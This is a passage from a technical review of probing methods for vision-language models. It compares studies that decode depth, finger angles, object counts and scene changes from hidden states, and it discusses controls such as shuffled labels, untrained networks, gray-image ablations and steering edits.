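When depth and height in the picture are strongly correlated, a depth probe may mostly be measuring height. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, studied cases where the farther object is not the higher one. In EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of spatial questions about images, the farther object is higher in 80.9% of the depth questions and lower in 10.7%. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 73.3% of the questions correctly when the farther object was higher and 41.7% when it was lower. Every model they tested did worse when the farther object was lower.

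Photographs in the two groups may differ in other ways, so the researchers also rendered scenes inside a tunnel. Objects can sit on its floor, walls or ceiling, so an object at any depth can appear high or low in the image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.776 when the farther object was higher and 0.360 when it was lower.

To look inside the models, they asked each question twice, with the two objects swapped, and subtracted the hidden states at the last token:

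δ = h(swapped question) − h(original question)

They flipped signs so that all the differences for distance should point toward "far", then averaged the cosine similarity between pairs of differences. This average, which they call coherence, equals 1 if every swap moves the hidden state in the same direction. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, coherence was 0.367 for left and right, 0.293 for above and below, and 0.043 for distance. Distance had the lowest coherence in every model they compared this way.

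They also measured whether "far" points the same way as "above":

¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

Each word here stands for the average difference vector of that category. If "above" and "below" are exact opposites, and so are "far" and "close", the index is the cosine between "above" and "far". The index ranged from 0.28 to 0.61, so the two directions overlapped in all the models.

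This method uses no trained probe and gives no R-squared, and distance can be easy to decode even when coherence is low. A coherence of 0.043 implies that about 4% of a typical difference vector's squared length lies along a shared direction. If the other 96% were spread evenly over 2,000 dimensions, the shared component would still be more than nine times the standard deviation of the noise along that direction, and a linear probe could tell "far" from "close" almost perfectly. Real noise is less evenly spread, so this calculation is only an illustration.

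Coherence also depends on whether the model answers correctly. The model produces its answer from the last token's hidden state, so a wrong answer may reverse the difference vector. If a model is right with probability p and the vectors reverse whenever it is wrong, coherence is multiplied by (2p − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.04 at 60%. Min and colleagues found that models with higher distance coherence in the tunnel scenes were more accurate on benchmark questions where the farther object is lower, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.80 on two benchmarks. Some of that correlation may arise because accuracy affects coherence as well as benchmark scores.

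The overlap between "above" and "far" has a similar problem. The researchers measured it on EmbSpatial-Bench images, where the farther object is usually the higher one. A model that represented height and distance separately could still show an overlap on these images if its last token encoded both. Testing a trained depth probe on the tunnel scenes would separate height from distance more cleanly.

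### Angles

Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether probes could recover angles, mainly how far each finger bends, from 8,000 photographs of hands. The probes were ridge regressions with a limit on the rank of the weight matrix, and their input was one layer's hidden state averaged over tokens. R-squared was 0.435 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.480 for the 7B version and 0.505 for Google's Gemma 3 4B. Five image encoders without a language model scored about 0.55.

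Finger angles were easiest to read at layer 0 in Gemma and layer 11 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and became harder to read in later layers. Depth in Qwen3-VL-4B was easiest to read in the middle layers. The models and targets differ, and so does the averaging, because Dan's probes read only the tokens covering the object.

Scores varied just as much between angles. Probes reached an R-squared of 0.559 for the middle joints of the fingers and 0.271 for the joints nearest the fingertips. The best image encoder reached 0.787 for a person's gaze direction. Probes also recovered the camera's focal length, with scores from 0.81 to 0.94.

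### Counts, and objects far away

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* tested probes for how many objects there are, whether an object is present, which side it is on and which way it faces. The researchers used a driving simulator to make sets of pictures that differ only in the property of interest, with objects 5 to 50 m away. They trained a separate classifier for each layer and distance, using different simulated towns for training and testing.

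The count probes classified the number of pedestrians or traffic barrels, from zero to four. For Ovis2.5, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters, accuracy on pedestrians at 10 m rose from 74% at layer 12 of the language model to 90% at layer 16. Chance is 20%, but the paper rescales accuracy so that chance is zero, which gives 67.6% and 87.8%. Count probes trained on simulated pedestrians were 61.5% to 90.4% accurate on 52 real street photographs, depending on the model.

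Probes were less accurate for more distant objects. They decoded the presence of a pedestrian almost perfectly up to 20 m and less well from 30 to 50 m. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the vision encoder, but they averaged over all image tokens, which dilutes the signal from small objects and must account for some of it. At 30 m, the box around a pedestrian measured 49 by 92 pixels, or 0.2% of the image. Apparent area shrinks with the square of distance, so the same pedestrian at 5 m would cover about 8%.

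Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though. Inside the language model, the probes also read the last token, which averaging doesn't affect. Accuracy for distant objects improved in the middle layers but remained lower than for near ones.

### Movement in a robot-control model

OpenVLA is a vision-language model trained to output robot arm movements. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, tested whether its hidden states predict how the scene will change. They represented each scene by the average of the model's input embeddings, e(t), and trained probes to predict

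Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

for K of 1, 3, 10 and 30 time steps. Predicting the future embedding itself would have been too easy, since one step changes the scene very little. The data came from 400 episodes of simulated robot tasks. Half of the probes were linear, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and half were small neural networks.

Of 128 probes on four layers, 123 had a positive R-squared. The researchers reran each of those 123 probes 100 times with shuffled targets, and every probe outperformed its shuffled versions at p < 0.01. They did not test the other five, so the "123 out of 123" result covers only probes that had already done better than predicting the mean.

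Shuffling is also a fairly weak test for video. Consecutive steps of an episode are similar, and a probe that only detects the task and its stage could predict the typical movement at that point. Shuffling the steps destroys that pattern too.

The comparison with the input embeddings is more informative because it tests what the model's processing adds. Probes on the hidden states did better than probes on the embeddings for every task group and time step. But for the hidden states, Molinari and colleagues took the best result from probes on the hidden states alone and probes on the hidden states and embeddings together. The embedding baseline had fewer features and fewer probes to choose from, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

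### Why the scores differ

| | Target | Hidden states | Data | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Depth relative to the scene's average | Image tokens covering the object | 7,002 objects | R-squared up to 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.95 from pixel measurements |
| Shkolnikov | Bend of each finger | Average over tokens | 8,000 images | R-squared of 0.44 to 0.51 in vision-language models | About 0.55 in image encoders |
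| *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* | Count, presence, side, direction | Average of image tokens, plus the last token | 500 images per class and distance | 90% for counts at 10 m in Ovis2.5 | 20% by chance |
| Molinari and colleagues | Change in the scene's embedding | Average over tokens | 400 episodes | R-squared above zero in 123 of 128 probes | Lower scores from input embeddings |
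| Min and colleagues | Direction of "far" | Difference at the last token | EmbSpatial-Bench images | Coherence of 0.04 to 0.18 | Higher for the other two axes |

How a probe combines tokens can change its score more than the choice of model does. Shkolnikov also probed image encoders for the direction a person's head points, using pictures where the face fills only part of the frame. The probe on DINOv2 had an R-squared of 0.532 when it used a plain average over patches and 0.892 when it learned how much weight to give each patch. Learned weights gave no improvement for tightly cropped pictures of objects.

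The traffic pictures give an even clearer case. Probes had to tell which of a truck's two blinkers was on. With an average over the whole picture, they did little better than chance throughout the vision encoder, because an average doesn't record where the light was. Averaging the left and right parts separately, with no change to the models, raised chance-corrected accuracy at 5 m to about 85% for Ovis2.5 and 73% for Qwen3-VL-2B.

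Sample size matters too. The traffic probes for yes-or-no properties were trained on 800 pictures at each distance, and the vectors in the language model could be 4,096 numbers long. Their test sets had 100 pictures, so an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Dan used thousands of objects and a penalty tuned over a wide range.

Targets differ in how directly the picture shows them. On a flat floor, an object's depth follows closely from its position in the frame, whereas estimating the bend of a fingertip may depend on a few pixels that another finger partly hides.

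The model's training also affects probe scores. Shkolnikov compared two image classifiers that had different architectures but were trained on the same labeled pictures. They scored 0.379 and 0.405 on finger angles. Encoders trained on pictures with captions, or on pictures without any labels, mostly scored about 0.15 higher. Five of these encoders scored within 0.012 of one another, even though some had quite dissimilar hidden states by the CKA measure.

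### Quantities stored along a curve

A linear probe can also do poorly because the model stores a quantity along a curve. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, represent whole numbers roughly as a helix. A number y appears in the hidden state partly as a linear term and partly as pairs of waves,

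cos(2πy/T) and sin(2πy/T)

with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The wave with period 10 acts like a clock hand that shows the last digit.

If a hidden state contained only one such pair, the success of a linear probe would depend on how many turns the data cover. When the values are evenly spread over n full turns, the best possible linear probe has an R-squared of

6 / (π²n²)

The best R-squared a linear probe can reach is 0.61 for one turn, 0.15 for two and 0.04 for four. Over half a turn it is 0.99, because one coordinate of the curve then changes almost linearly with the quantity. For water depths from 0 to 40 cm, a wave with a period of 100 cm would therefore be easy for a linear probe to read and a wave with a period of 10 cm almost useless to it, although the shorter wave gives the more precise position within each 10 cm.

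The helix has a linear term, which a linear probe can detect. But if that term explains little of the variation in the hidden states, a strong ridge penalty will suppress it, and a few hundred examples may be too few to find it. A curved code alone pushes R-squared toward zero, but a clearly negative score still requires one of the fitting or transfer failures discussed earlier.

A researcher who suspects such a code can train linear probes to predict cos(2πy/T) and sin(2πy/T) instead of y, then convert the two predictions back to an angle. A classifier with one output per value, or a small neural network, would also work. No result here shows that vision-language models store depth this way. Such a code is most plausible near the point where the model writes the depth as a number, because Kantamneni and Tegmark studied numbers in text.

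Some targets are themselves circular. An object's rotation angle in degrees can jump from 180 to −180 when the object barely turns, so a linear probe for the angle makes large errors near that point. Predicting the angle's sine and cosine avoids the problem here too.

### Probes and the model's own answers

Probes are often more accurate than the models' own answers. On finger angles, Shkolnikov's probe of Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an average error of 7.28 degrees, while the model's best written answers, with three examples in the prompt, were off by 20.0 degrees. (The paper's headline figure of 6.1 degrees comes from SigLIP 2, a separate image encoder.) In the traffic pictures of a truck at 5 m, InternVL3.5 was near chance at naming the active blinker, but a probe on its last token was almost always right.

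That study calls this a cognitive failure, meaning that the information is present but the model doesn't connect it to the right words. It calls cases where even the probe can't recover the information perceptual failures. The distinction is useful, but a probe can also outperform the model's answers because the probe was trained on the task and the model wasn't.

For finger angles, the probe's R-squared of 0.435 implies that always guessing the average angles would give an error of about 7.28/√0.565 = 9.7 degrees, if the probe's errors and the mean predictor's have distributions of roughly the same shape. That is about half the 20.0-degree error of the model's written answers. The probe's own error is 7.28 degrees, so most of its advantage over the written answers could come from learning the dataset's typical finger angles from 6,400 labeled images.

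MediaPipe Hands, a hand-tracking program, had an R-squared of −2.44 on the same images without being trained on them, which means its squared error was 3.4 times that of the mean predictor. The program does detect how fingers bend, but its estimates come from a single camera view while the labels come from several, and a mismatch of this kind is enough to produce an error that large.

A probe for a yes-or-no question also learns a threshold. Suppose a model's preference for "left" over "right" is +3 when the left blinker is on and +1 when the right one is. The model answers "left" every time and scores 50%, while a probe that learns to put the threshold at +2 scores 100%. The model's own output already separates the two cases, so subtracting 2 from its preference would correct its answers.

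Dan computed the truth of the statements from the positions that the probe recovered from Qwen3-VL-4B and got 80.2% right, while the model's own answers were right 61.8% of the time. But his code also used the objects' true sizes and the exact definition of each relation, which the model had to work out itself. Even with perfect information about the scene, given as ground coordinates in text, the model answered only 53.0% of the statements correctly.

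Dan also asked the models to map the scene from above by listing each object's position. The ratio of depth to width in the 4B model's maps was a median of 25% of the true ratio, and in the 8B model's maps it was 31%. Maps computed from the probes had almost exactly the right ratio, but any reader trained on true positions would produce such maps, and the ridge reader of pixel measurements also did.

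The 8B model's maps were reversed in 98% of the usable cases, with nearer objects placed farther away. Apart from the reversal, the order was close to correct, with a median rank correlation of −0.89. The model was probably copying the picture's row numbers, which are larger for nearer objects because those objects are lower in the picture.

At the token where the 4B model answers, a probe trained to judge the statements was right on 65.8% of the hardest ones, where the picture cue is wrong (excluding the "closer" statements). The model itself was right on 51.0%. The probe was evidently learning the relations from its labels, so its higher score doesn't show that the model had worked out the answer and then failed to give it. The probe's lead over the model grew with its training data, from 3 points with 240 statements to 15 points with 960, and boosted trees given only pixel measurements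 and the terms of the statement scored 65.2%.

Training the model on the task makes the comparison fairer. Shkolnikov fine-tuned two models on 2,000 labeled hand images, less than a third as many as the probes had. The average error of Gemma 3's written answers fell to 6.51 degrees, compared with 6.59 for its probe, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's fell to 7.45, compared with 7.28. R-squared remained lower for the answers, at 0.400 against 0.505 for Gemma and 0.299 against 0.435 for Qwen, because a few answers were badly wrong. The written answers could therefore become about as accurate as the probe with little training. This doesn't prove that the untuned models already had all the information they needed, because fine-tuning changes the hidden states as well as the answers.

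A less demanding option is to keep the model unchanged and fit a straight line from its answers to the true values on the training pictures. If a model answers 30, 40 and 50 cm when the water is 10, 15 and 20 cm deep, its R-squared is −37.5, but halving each answer and subtracting 5 makes all three exact. This correction uses the true values to adjust the answers' units, offset and scale, as fitting a probe does. If the probe still predicts better than the corrected answers on new pictures, that is stronger evidence that the model encodes something it fails to express.

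## Controls that test where a decodable signal comes from

A probe with thousands of weights can sometimes learn a task by itself, using the hidden states only to recognize which example it has been given. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. They then trained the same probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be labeled a preposition. ELMo wasn't trained on these random labels, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorizing its label.

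Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task, but it could also memorize almost any labeling of the vocabulary. The linear probe memorized a good deal too, but the network memorized more, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

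Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognize from the first layer, so probes there rely more on recognizing them.

But subtracting the control accuracy doesn't leave a pure measure of what the model encodes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy on a language model drops substantially when random weights replace the trained ones. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the hidden states, as well as on the probe's capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that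 its ideal solution is pure memorization.

### Shuffled depths

To use a control task for depth, we have to decide what receives a random value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying AI models' internals, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If every picture gets its own random depth, the held-out score is the no-signal baseline described earlier. That score doesn't measure memorization in Hewitt and Liang's sense, which depends on the same words appearing in both the training and test data.

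A closer equivalent gives each street one random depth and uses it for all pictures of that street. If pictures of the same street are in both the training and test sets, a probe that recognizes streets will predict these random depths well. If the researcher splits the data by street, the probe should do no better than always predicting the mean depth.

Shuffling depths only among objects in the same scene shows how much of a probe's score could come from telling scenes apart. In the earlier example with an indoor scene and a street scene, a probe that only distinguishes the two scenes scores 0.97. It would still score about 0.97 after this shuffle, because each scene's average depth stays the same. A score of 0.98 on the unshuffled depths would then be only weak evidence that the probe can tell objects in the same scene apart.

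Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used shuffling for continuous quantities. They trained probes to predict the coordinates and populations of cities and countries from language models' representations of their names. They then randomly permuted the true values, retrained the probes, and averaged the error over ten repetitions. Their score, probe error reduction, is

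1 − (error with true values) / (error with shuffled values)

If the errors are squared errors and the scored values have the same variance with and without shuffling, the error reduction equals 1 − (1 − R²) / (1 − R²_shuffled), where R²_shuffled is the score with shuffled values. An R-squared of −0.30 at one layer of the flood-depth model would give an error reduction of 0 if shuffled depths also scored −0.30, and 0.19 if they scored −0.60. The shuffled score helps to interpret a negative R-squared when the penalty is unknown.

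A large error reduction can also come from a high error on the control. When Liétard and colleagues predicted country populations with a linear probe, GPT-2 had the largest error of the six models on the real populations. It still had the highest error reduction, 0.372, because its error on shuffled populations was even larger. A paper should report both errors as well as their ratio.

Ten shuffles are enough for a rough average but not for a strong statistical test. If the order of the values doesn't matter, the real probe will score higher than all ten shuffled ones in 1 case out of 11. A p-value below 0.01 requires at least 100 shuffles.

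### Untrained networks

If a probe does better with the true depths than with shuffled depths, the hidden states are related to depth, but the relation may not come from the model's training. Information about an image can survive a network with random weights, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits. The usual baseline is the same architecture with newly initialized weights, probed in the same way.

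Kutluozen and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of DINOv3 on their rendered scenes of people and animals. Probes on the single token that summarizes each picture recovered the figures' positions with an R-squared of 0.88 for the trained network. The untrained network reached 0.66 when the probe's penalty was tuned to its features. Under the original fixed penalty, it scored 0.41 for people and 0.17 for the smaller animals, compared with 0.89 and 0.87 for the trained network. The gap for animals remained after they tuned the penalty, so training mattered most for small objects.

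On 3D Shapes, a standard set of simple rendered scenes, trained and untrained networks were equally easy to decode, so a high score on this dataset is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

A linear probe can decode a quantity even from an untrained network, because with enough random features it can approximate any sufficiently smooth function of the input. Kutluozen and colleagues give a version of this known result. In their simulation with two underlying quantities, probes on an untrained network reached an R-squared of nearly 1 with about 100 units.

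In a vision-language model, the researcher also has to choose which parts to randomize. Randomizing everything tests whether training matters. Keeping the trained vision encoder and randomizing only the language model tests what the language model adds. Hewitt and Liang similarly placed an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe on this hybrid was 96.3% accurate on parts of speech, almost as accurate as on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Judging by accuracy alone, the trained layer seemed to add almost nothing, but the control task suggested that the two probes succeeded in different ways.

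For depth in Qwen3-VL-4B, the hybrid would probably score well too, since probes already reach 0.86 at the input to the language model.

### Removing the picture

In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models use the picture when they answer questions about directions that a probe can decode. They studied 14 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on six families of language models. They selected 1,047 questions from ViewSpatial-Bench that ask where one object is relative to another from the camera's perspective. They kept only questions whose answer lies along a single axis (left or right, above or below, front or back).

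Their most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained a logistic regression to predict the correct direction from 50 principal components of the hidden state at the token where the model answers. They then had the model choose between the two possible directions, listed in random order, and compared its answers when it was shown the real picture with its answers when it was shown each of five replacements. The simplest replacement was a gray image of the same size. Another was a real picture from a different question about the same axis, which avoids the objection that a blank image is unlike anything the model saw in training.

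The answers are scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for the two directions, so a model that always says "above" gets 50%.

| | Left or right | Above or below | Front or back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 518 | 376 | 153 |
| Probe accuracy | 84.9% | 94.1% | 77.2% |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 57% | 63% | 55% |
| Answers, real picture | 82.6% | 69.8% | 31.6% |
| Answers, gray image | 50.7% | 70.3% | 46.3% |
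| Answers, black image | 49.6% | 70.1% | 44.2% |
| Answers, random noise | 47.4% | 66.5% | 42.7% |
| Answers, scrambled patches | 54.1% | 60.5% | 48.9% |
| Answers, wrong picture | 50.7% | 68.6% | 45.7% |

The probe does well on all three axes, but the model's answers differ greatly between them. For left and right, the answers are mostly correct and depend on the image, since accuracy falls to chance without the correct picture. For front and back, the model does worse than chance with the picture and close to chance without it, so its answers depend on the image but tend to be reversed. For above and below, a gray image makes no difference, and Liao and colleagues conclude that the answers come from a prior, meaning a tendency toward certain answers that doesn't depend on the picture.

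The vertical axis is the most decodable of the three, and it also seemed to respond best to an intervention. Amplifying the vertical direction inside the model raised unbalanced accuracy from 58.5% to 79%. This gain did not come from better use of the picture, because the same change raised unbalanced accuracy by 19 points when the image was gray.

The vertical prior can't just be a tendency to answer "above", as Liao and colleagues describe it. A fixed tendency would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the model gets 70% without a picture. By their estimate, it is right for about 99% of objects that are above and 40% of those that are below, so it says "below" far more often when that is correct. The question must contain clues, probably the names of the objects, since a lamp is usually above a table. The effect may be larger in other models. Qwen3-VL-8B has a balanced accuracy of 94.6%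 on this axis with real pictures. If it does about as well without them, as Liao and colleagues report for capable models in general, the text of the questions is nearly enough to answer them.

Scrambling the picture also lowered vertical accuracy by 9 points, which is hard to reconcile with a model that ignores the picture entirely.

The reversed answers for depth are also ambiguous, because accuracy below chance could come from the benchmark's labels rather than the model. If the labels use the opposite convention for front and back, or many of them are wrong, a model that judges depth correctly will score below chance with the picture and at chance without it.

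Other results from the paper fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 99.5% of front-or-behind questions correctly on What'sUp, a set of simple tabletop photographs, and 72.8% of questions about which object is closer to the camera on 3DSRBench. When it was given the wrong picture, its accuracy fell to about chance on both. Yet accuracy on ViewSpatial-Bench was still only 32.7% when the questions asked about "closer" and "farther". The newest model in the study, Qwen3-VL-8B, had the lowest depth accuracy, 22.4%, as one would expect if models with better perception disagreed more often with faulty labels. Liao and colleagues instead take the difference between benchmarks as evidence that the models have learned a conflicting frame of reference for one type of question. Having people relabel the 153 depth questions would help decide between the two explanations.

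The pattern is also less uniform across models than the abstract suggests. Six of the 14 models score below 40% on depth, but five score between 47% and 53%, which is indistinguishable from guessing with so few questions. Three models are near chance even on left and right.

This experiment tests the model's answers without the picture, but it does not test the probe. It strongly suggests that the 94.1% vertical score reflects clues in the text, but confirming this would require training and testing the probe on hidden states from gray images. Zou and Marttinen run a gray-image test for depth order. With a fixed prompt, gray images would give the probe identical hidden states, so R-squared for a continuous quantity would be at most zero.

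This control matters less for the flood-depth study than for most, because its balanced images prevent a probe from predicting depth from the vehicle's name. The signal behind the tuned model's R-squared of about 0.55 therefore almost certainly comes from the images.

### What word statistics can predict

When the text does contain clues, a researcher can measure how well those clues alone predict the quantity. *World Properties without World Models* does this for claims that language models have an internal map and timeline of the world. Those claims rest partly on probes that predict where a place is, or when a historical figure died, from a language model's hidden state for the name. The paper repeats the analysis with static word vectors, which summarize which other words a word tends to appear near and are the same in every sentence. The paper represents a name by averaging the vectors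 of its words, so no network processes the name.

The data are 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark released with an earlier probing study. All predictors use ridge regression with a tuned penalty. The paper also tests Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article and so can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. The results below are for test items that have such a vector.

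| What the probe reads | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R² for year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B hidden states | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B hidden states | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

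Simple word vectors account for about half of the variance. The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and come close to Llama-2 on year of death. This comparison somewhat favors the article vectors, because each is already matched to the correct place or person, while a language model has to infer the identity from the name. The article vectors are also derived from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets.

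R-squared does not reflect one advantage of the language models here. Pythia's typical error on places is half that of the article vectors, although their R-squared values are nearly the same. Pythia must make some very large errors that offset its greater accuracy on most places.

Much of the signal consists of broad categories, such as which country a place is in. Using the average coordinates of a place's true country as the prediction gives an R-squared of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlate at only 0.36 with true latitude and 0.24 with true longitude. A good overall score therefore mostly shows that the hidden states identify the country, and word associations can also supply that information.

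The probes also failed to extrapolate to continents left out of training. When the paper held out each continent in turn, R-squared was negative for every representation. With Llama-2, it was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas held out, the median longitude error was 152 degrees. The probe had learned directions in the hidden states that separate the remaining continents, but those directions did not place the Americas correctly.

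To see how much the two kinds of representation overlap, the paper subtracted from Llama-2's hidden states everything a linear map could predict from the word vectors. This removed at most a third of the hidden states' variance, but the R-squared for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions had almost no effect.

The paper claims that decoding alone can't show whether language models have internal maps. Llama-2 does better than the static vectors, and the difference could reflect richer word associations or a different kind of representation.

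For images, the corresponding baseline is a model trained only on the input, such as Dan's boosted trees, which predicted depth from pixel measurements better than the probe did from hidden states. A similar baseline for the prompt text would be a classifier trained on static word vectors for the two object names in ViewSpatial-Bench, which would show how many of the above-or-below questions can be answered without the image.

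### A perfect probe on a small share of the variance

A signal that passes all of these tests may still be a very small part of the hidden state. Kutluozen and colleagues measure its size with reverse predictivity. They fit a reverse probe, which predicts the hidden state from the quantities instead of the quantities from the hidden state. The reverse probe's R-squared is the share of the hidden state's total variance that a linear function of the quantities explains.

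They construct a case in which the two scores are far apart. The hidden state contains k uncorrelated quantities, each with a variance of 1, and M other numbers, each with a variance of s² and no correlation with the quantities. A linear probe can simply read off the k quantities, so the forward R-squared is 1. The reverse score is

k / (k + s²M)

If one of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state is depth, and the other 4,095 have the same variance but are unrelated to depth, a linear probe can decode depth perfectly even though depth explains only 1/4,096, or about 0.02%, of the hidden state's variance. That share is the reverse R-squared.

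Depth's share of the variance affects whether a probe will find the signal with limited data. A perfect probe exists in this example, but a minimum-norm probe fitted to 384 examples has an expected score of only 384/4,096, or 0.09. Suppose instead that depth varies five times as much as each of the other numbers, along a direction spread over many columns, so that standardizing the columns doesn't undo the change. Depth then accounts for 0.6% of the variance, and a similar calculation gives an expected score of about 0.91. A change this small could account for much of the rise in probe scores after fine-tuning on flood depth.

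In real models, the share of variance explained is larger than in this example but still modest. The 12 positions that probes recovered from DINOv3 with an R-squared of 0.88 explain 18% of the variance of its summary token, compared with 2% in the untrained version. Twelve quantities can't explain more variance than the 12 strongest directions in the hidden states contain, which is 61% for the underwater scenes. The trained network reaches about a third of that maximum.

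A probe can decode positions more accurately even when they account for a smaller share of the representation's variance. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, the forward R-squared rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the reverse score fell from 0.257 to 0.169. A larger model may encode positions more precisely while also encoding many other things. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect any particular set of quantities to account for most of the variance in a general-purpose model. A low reverse score is evidence against the claim that a model's representation is organized around depth, but depth can still be decodable.

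### What the controls leave standing

A linear probe with an R-squared of 0.93 on new scenes predicts depth accurately, even if pixel measurements do as well or an untrained network comes close. That accuracy is enough for some purposes, such as building a depth estimator on top of a frozen model.

The controls also have flaws. If an untrained network scores well, for example, its architecture preserves information about the picture, but the trained network may still have learned to represent that information more usefully.

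The controls affect what we can conclude from a probe's score. If a probe scores higher than one trained on shuffled depths but no higher than one trained on an untrained network's hidden states, the model's hidden states contain depth information, but there is no evidence that training put it there or made it easier to read. If the probe beats the untrained network but not a simple predictor given only the input, training may have made depth easier to extract without adding anything that the predictor couldn't compute from the picture. Comparisons between models are often safer than single scores, because both models are tested on the same pictures, prompts and labels.

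None of these controls can show that the model uses the depth signal. Shuffling labels changes the probe's training data, and static vectors and pixel measurements bypass the model. Reverse predictivity describes the hidden states but not their effect on the answer. Even a direction with very little variance could determine the answer if later layers give it a large weight.

Replacing the picture with a gray image comes closest to testing whether the model uses the depth it encodes, because it can change the model's answers. But a gray image removes every visual cue, including an object's size and its height in the frame. A model could encode depth accurately and still decide which of two objects is closer by comparing their heights in the frame. With a gray image, it would lose the depth signal and its accuracy would fall to chance, whether it had used depth or height.

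## Interventions that test whether the model uses the signal

To change depth alone, a researcher can edit the hidden states and leave the picture as it is. To show that the model uses the depth signal, the edit has to move the answer in the predicted way, and further than adding a random vector of the same length does, because any large change to the hidden states can disturb the output.

A linear probe suggests one such edit. If its weights are w, the shortest edit that raises its reading by D is

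Δh = D w / ‖w‖²

Many other edits raise the probe's reading by the same amount, and the model may respond to them differently. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is depth plus some interference, and the second is the interference alone. A probe can recover depth exactly by subtracting the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The shortest edit that raises the reading by 10 cm adds 5 to the first number and subtracts 5 from the second. When the water is actually 10 cm deeper, however, the first number rises by 10 and the second doesn't change.

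As a quantity grows, the hidden states move in a direction that Dan calls the quantity's encoding direction, which is (1, 0) here. He estimates it by regressing the hidden states on the quantity, the reverse of the usual probe, which predicts the quantity from the hidden states. Zou and Marttinen instead edit the hidden states along the probe's direction.

### Strengthening the depth order in Qwen3-VL

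Zou and Marttinen rendered pairs of simple objects in a room and set each object's size and height in the picture independently of its depth. They asked each model which object was closer, A or B. When the closer object was also larger and lower in the picture, as is common in photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.4% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 50.2% when the closer object looked smaller and to 42.8% when it was higher. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B was right 7.4% of the time when the closer object was higher, so it chose the lower one almost every time.

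From the two objects' averaged hidden states, c(A) and c(B), they compute

z = v · (c(A) − c(B))

where v is the direction of their depth-order probe, rescaled to length 1. A positive z means that A is closer. They trained the probe on scenes where neither size nor height predicts depth. On the scenes where the closer object is higher, z was right 99.0% of the time, against 42.8% for the model's answers. In at least 56% of these scenes, then, the hidden states contained the correct order while the model gave the wrong answer.

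This signal depends on the picture. With the question, the direction and the token positions unchanged, accuracy on these scenes fell from 99% to 63% with a gray image and to 49% with a picture of another scene. On photographs where the closer object is higher, it fell from 82.6% to about 40% with either replacement. The researchers still averaged over the positions where the objects had been, and the hidden states there may encode those positions, which could explain why some of these scores differ from 50%. The rendered rooms also contain fog that thickens with distance and a light at the camera, so v may partly track haze or brightness rather than geometry alone.

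Zou and Marttinen then strengthened the order that the hidden states already contained. They changed every token of the two objects as follows:

tokens of A: h′ = h + α m sign(z) v

tokens of B: h′ = h − α m sign(z) v

Here m is the average length of the hidden states at that layer, and α sets the strength of the edit. The sign comes from z, not from the true depths, so the edit is wrong whenever the readout is wrong. If the two objects share no tokens, the edit increases the magnitude of z by 2αm and keeps its sign. Tuning on separate development data gave layer 7 and an α of 1 for the rendered scenes.

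| Change to Qwen3-VL-8B | Closer object smaller | Closer object higher | Both cues right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 42.8% | 94.4% |
| Depth direction, at the objects' tokens | 90.8% | 71.4% | 99.6% |
| Difference between class averages | 66.6% | 57.4% | 88.8% |
| Random direction | 51.6% | 41.5% | 94.6% |
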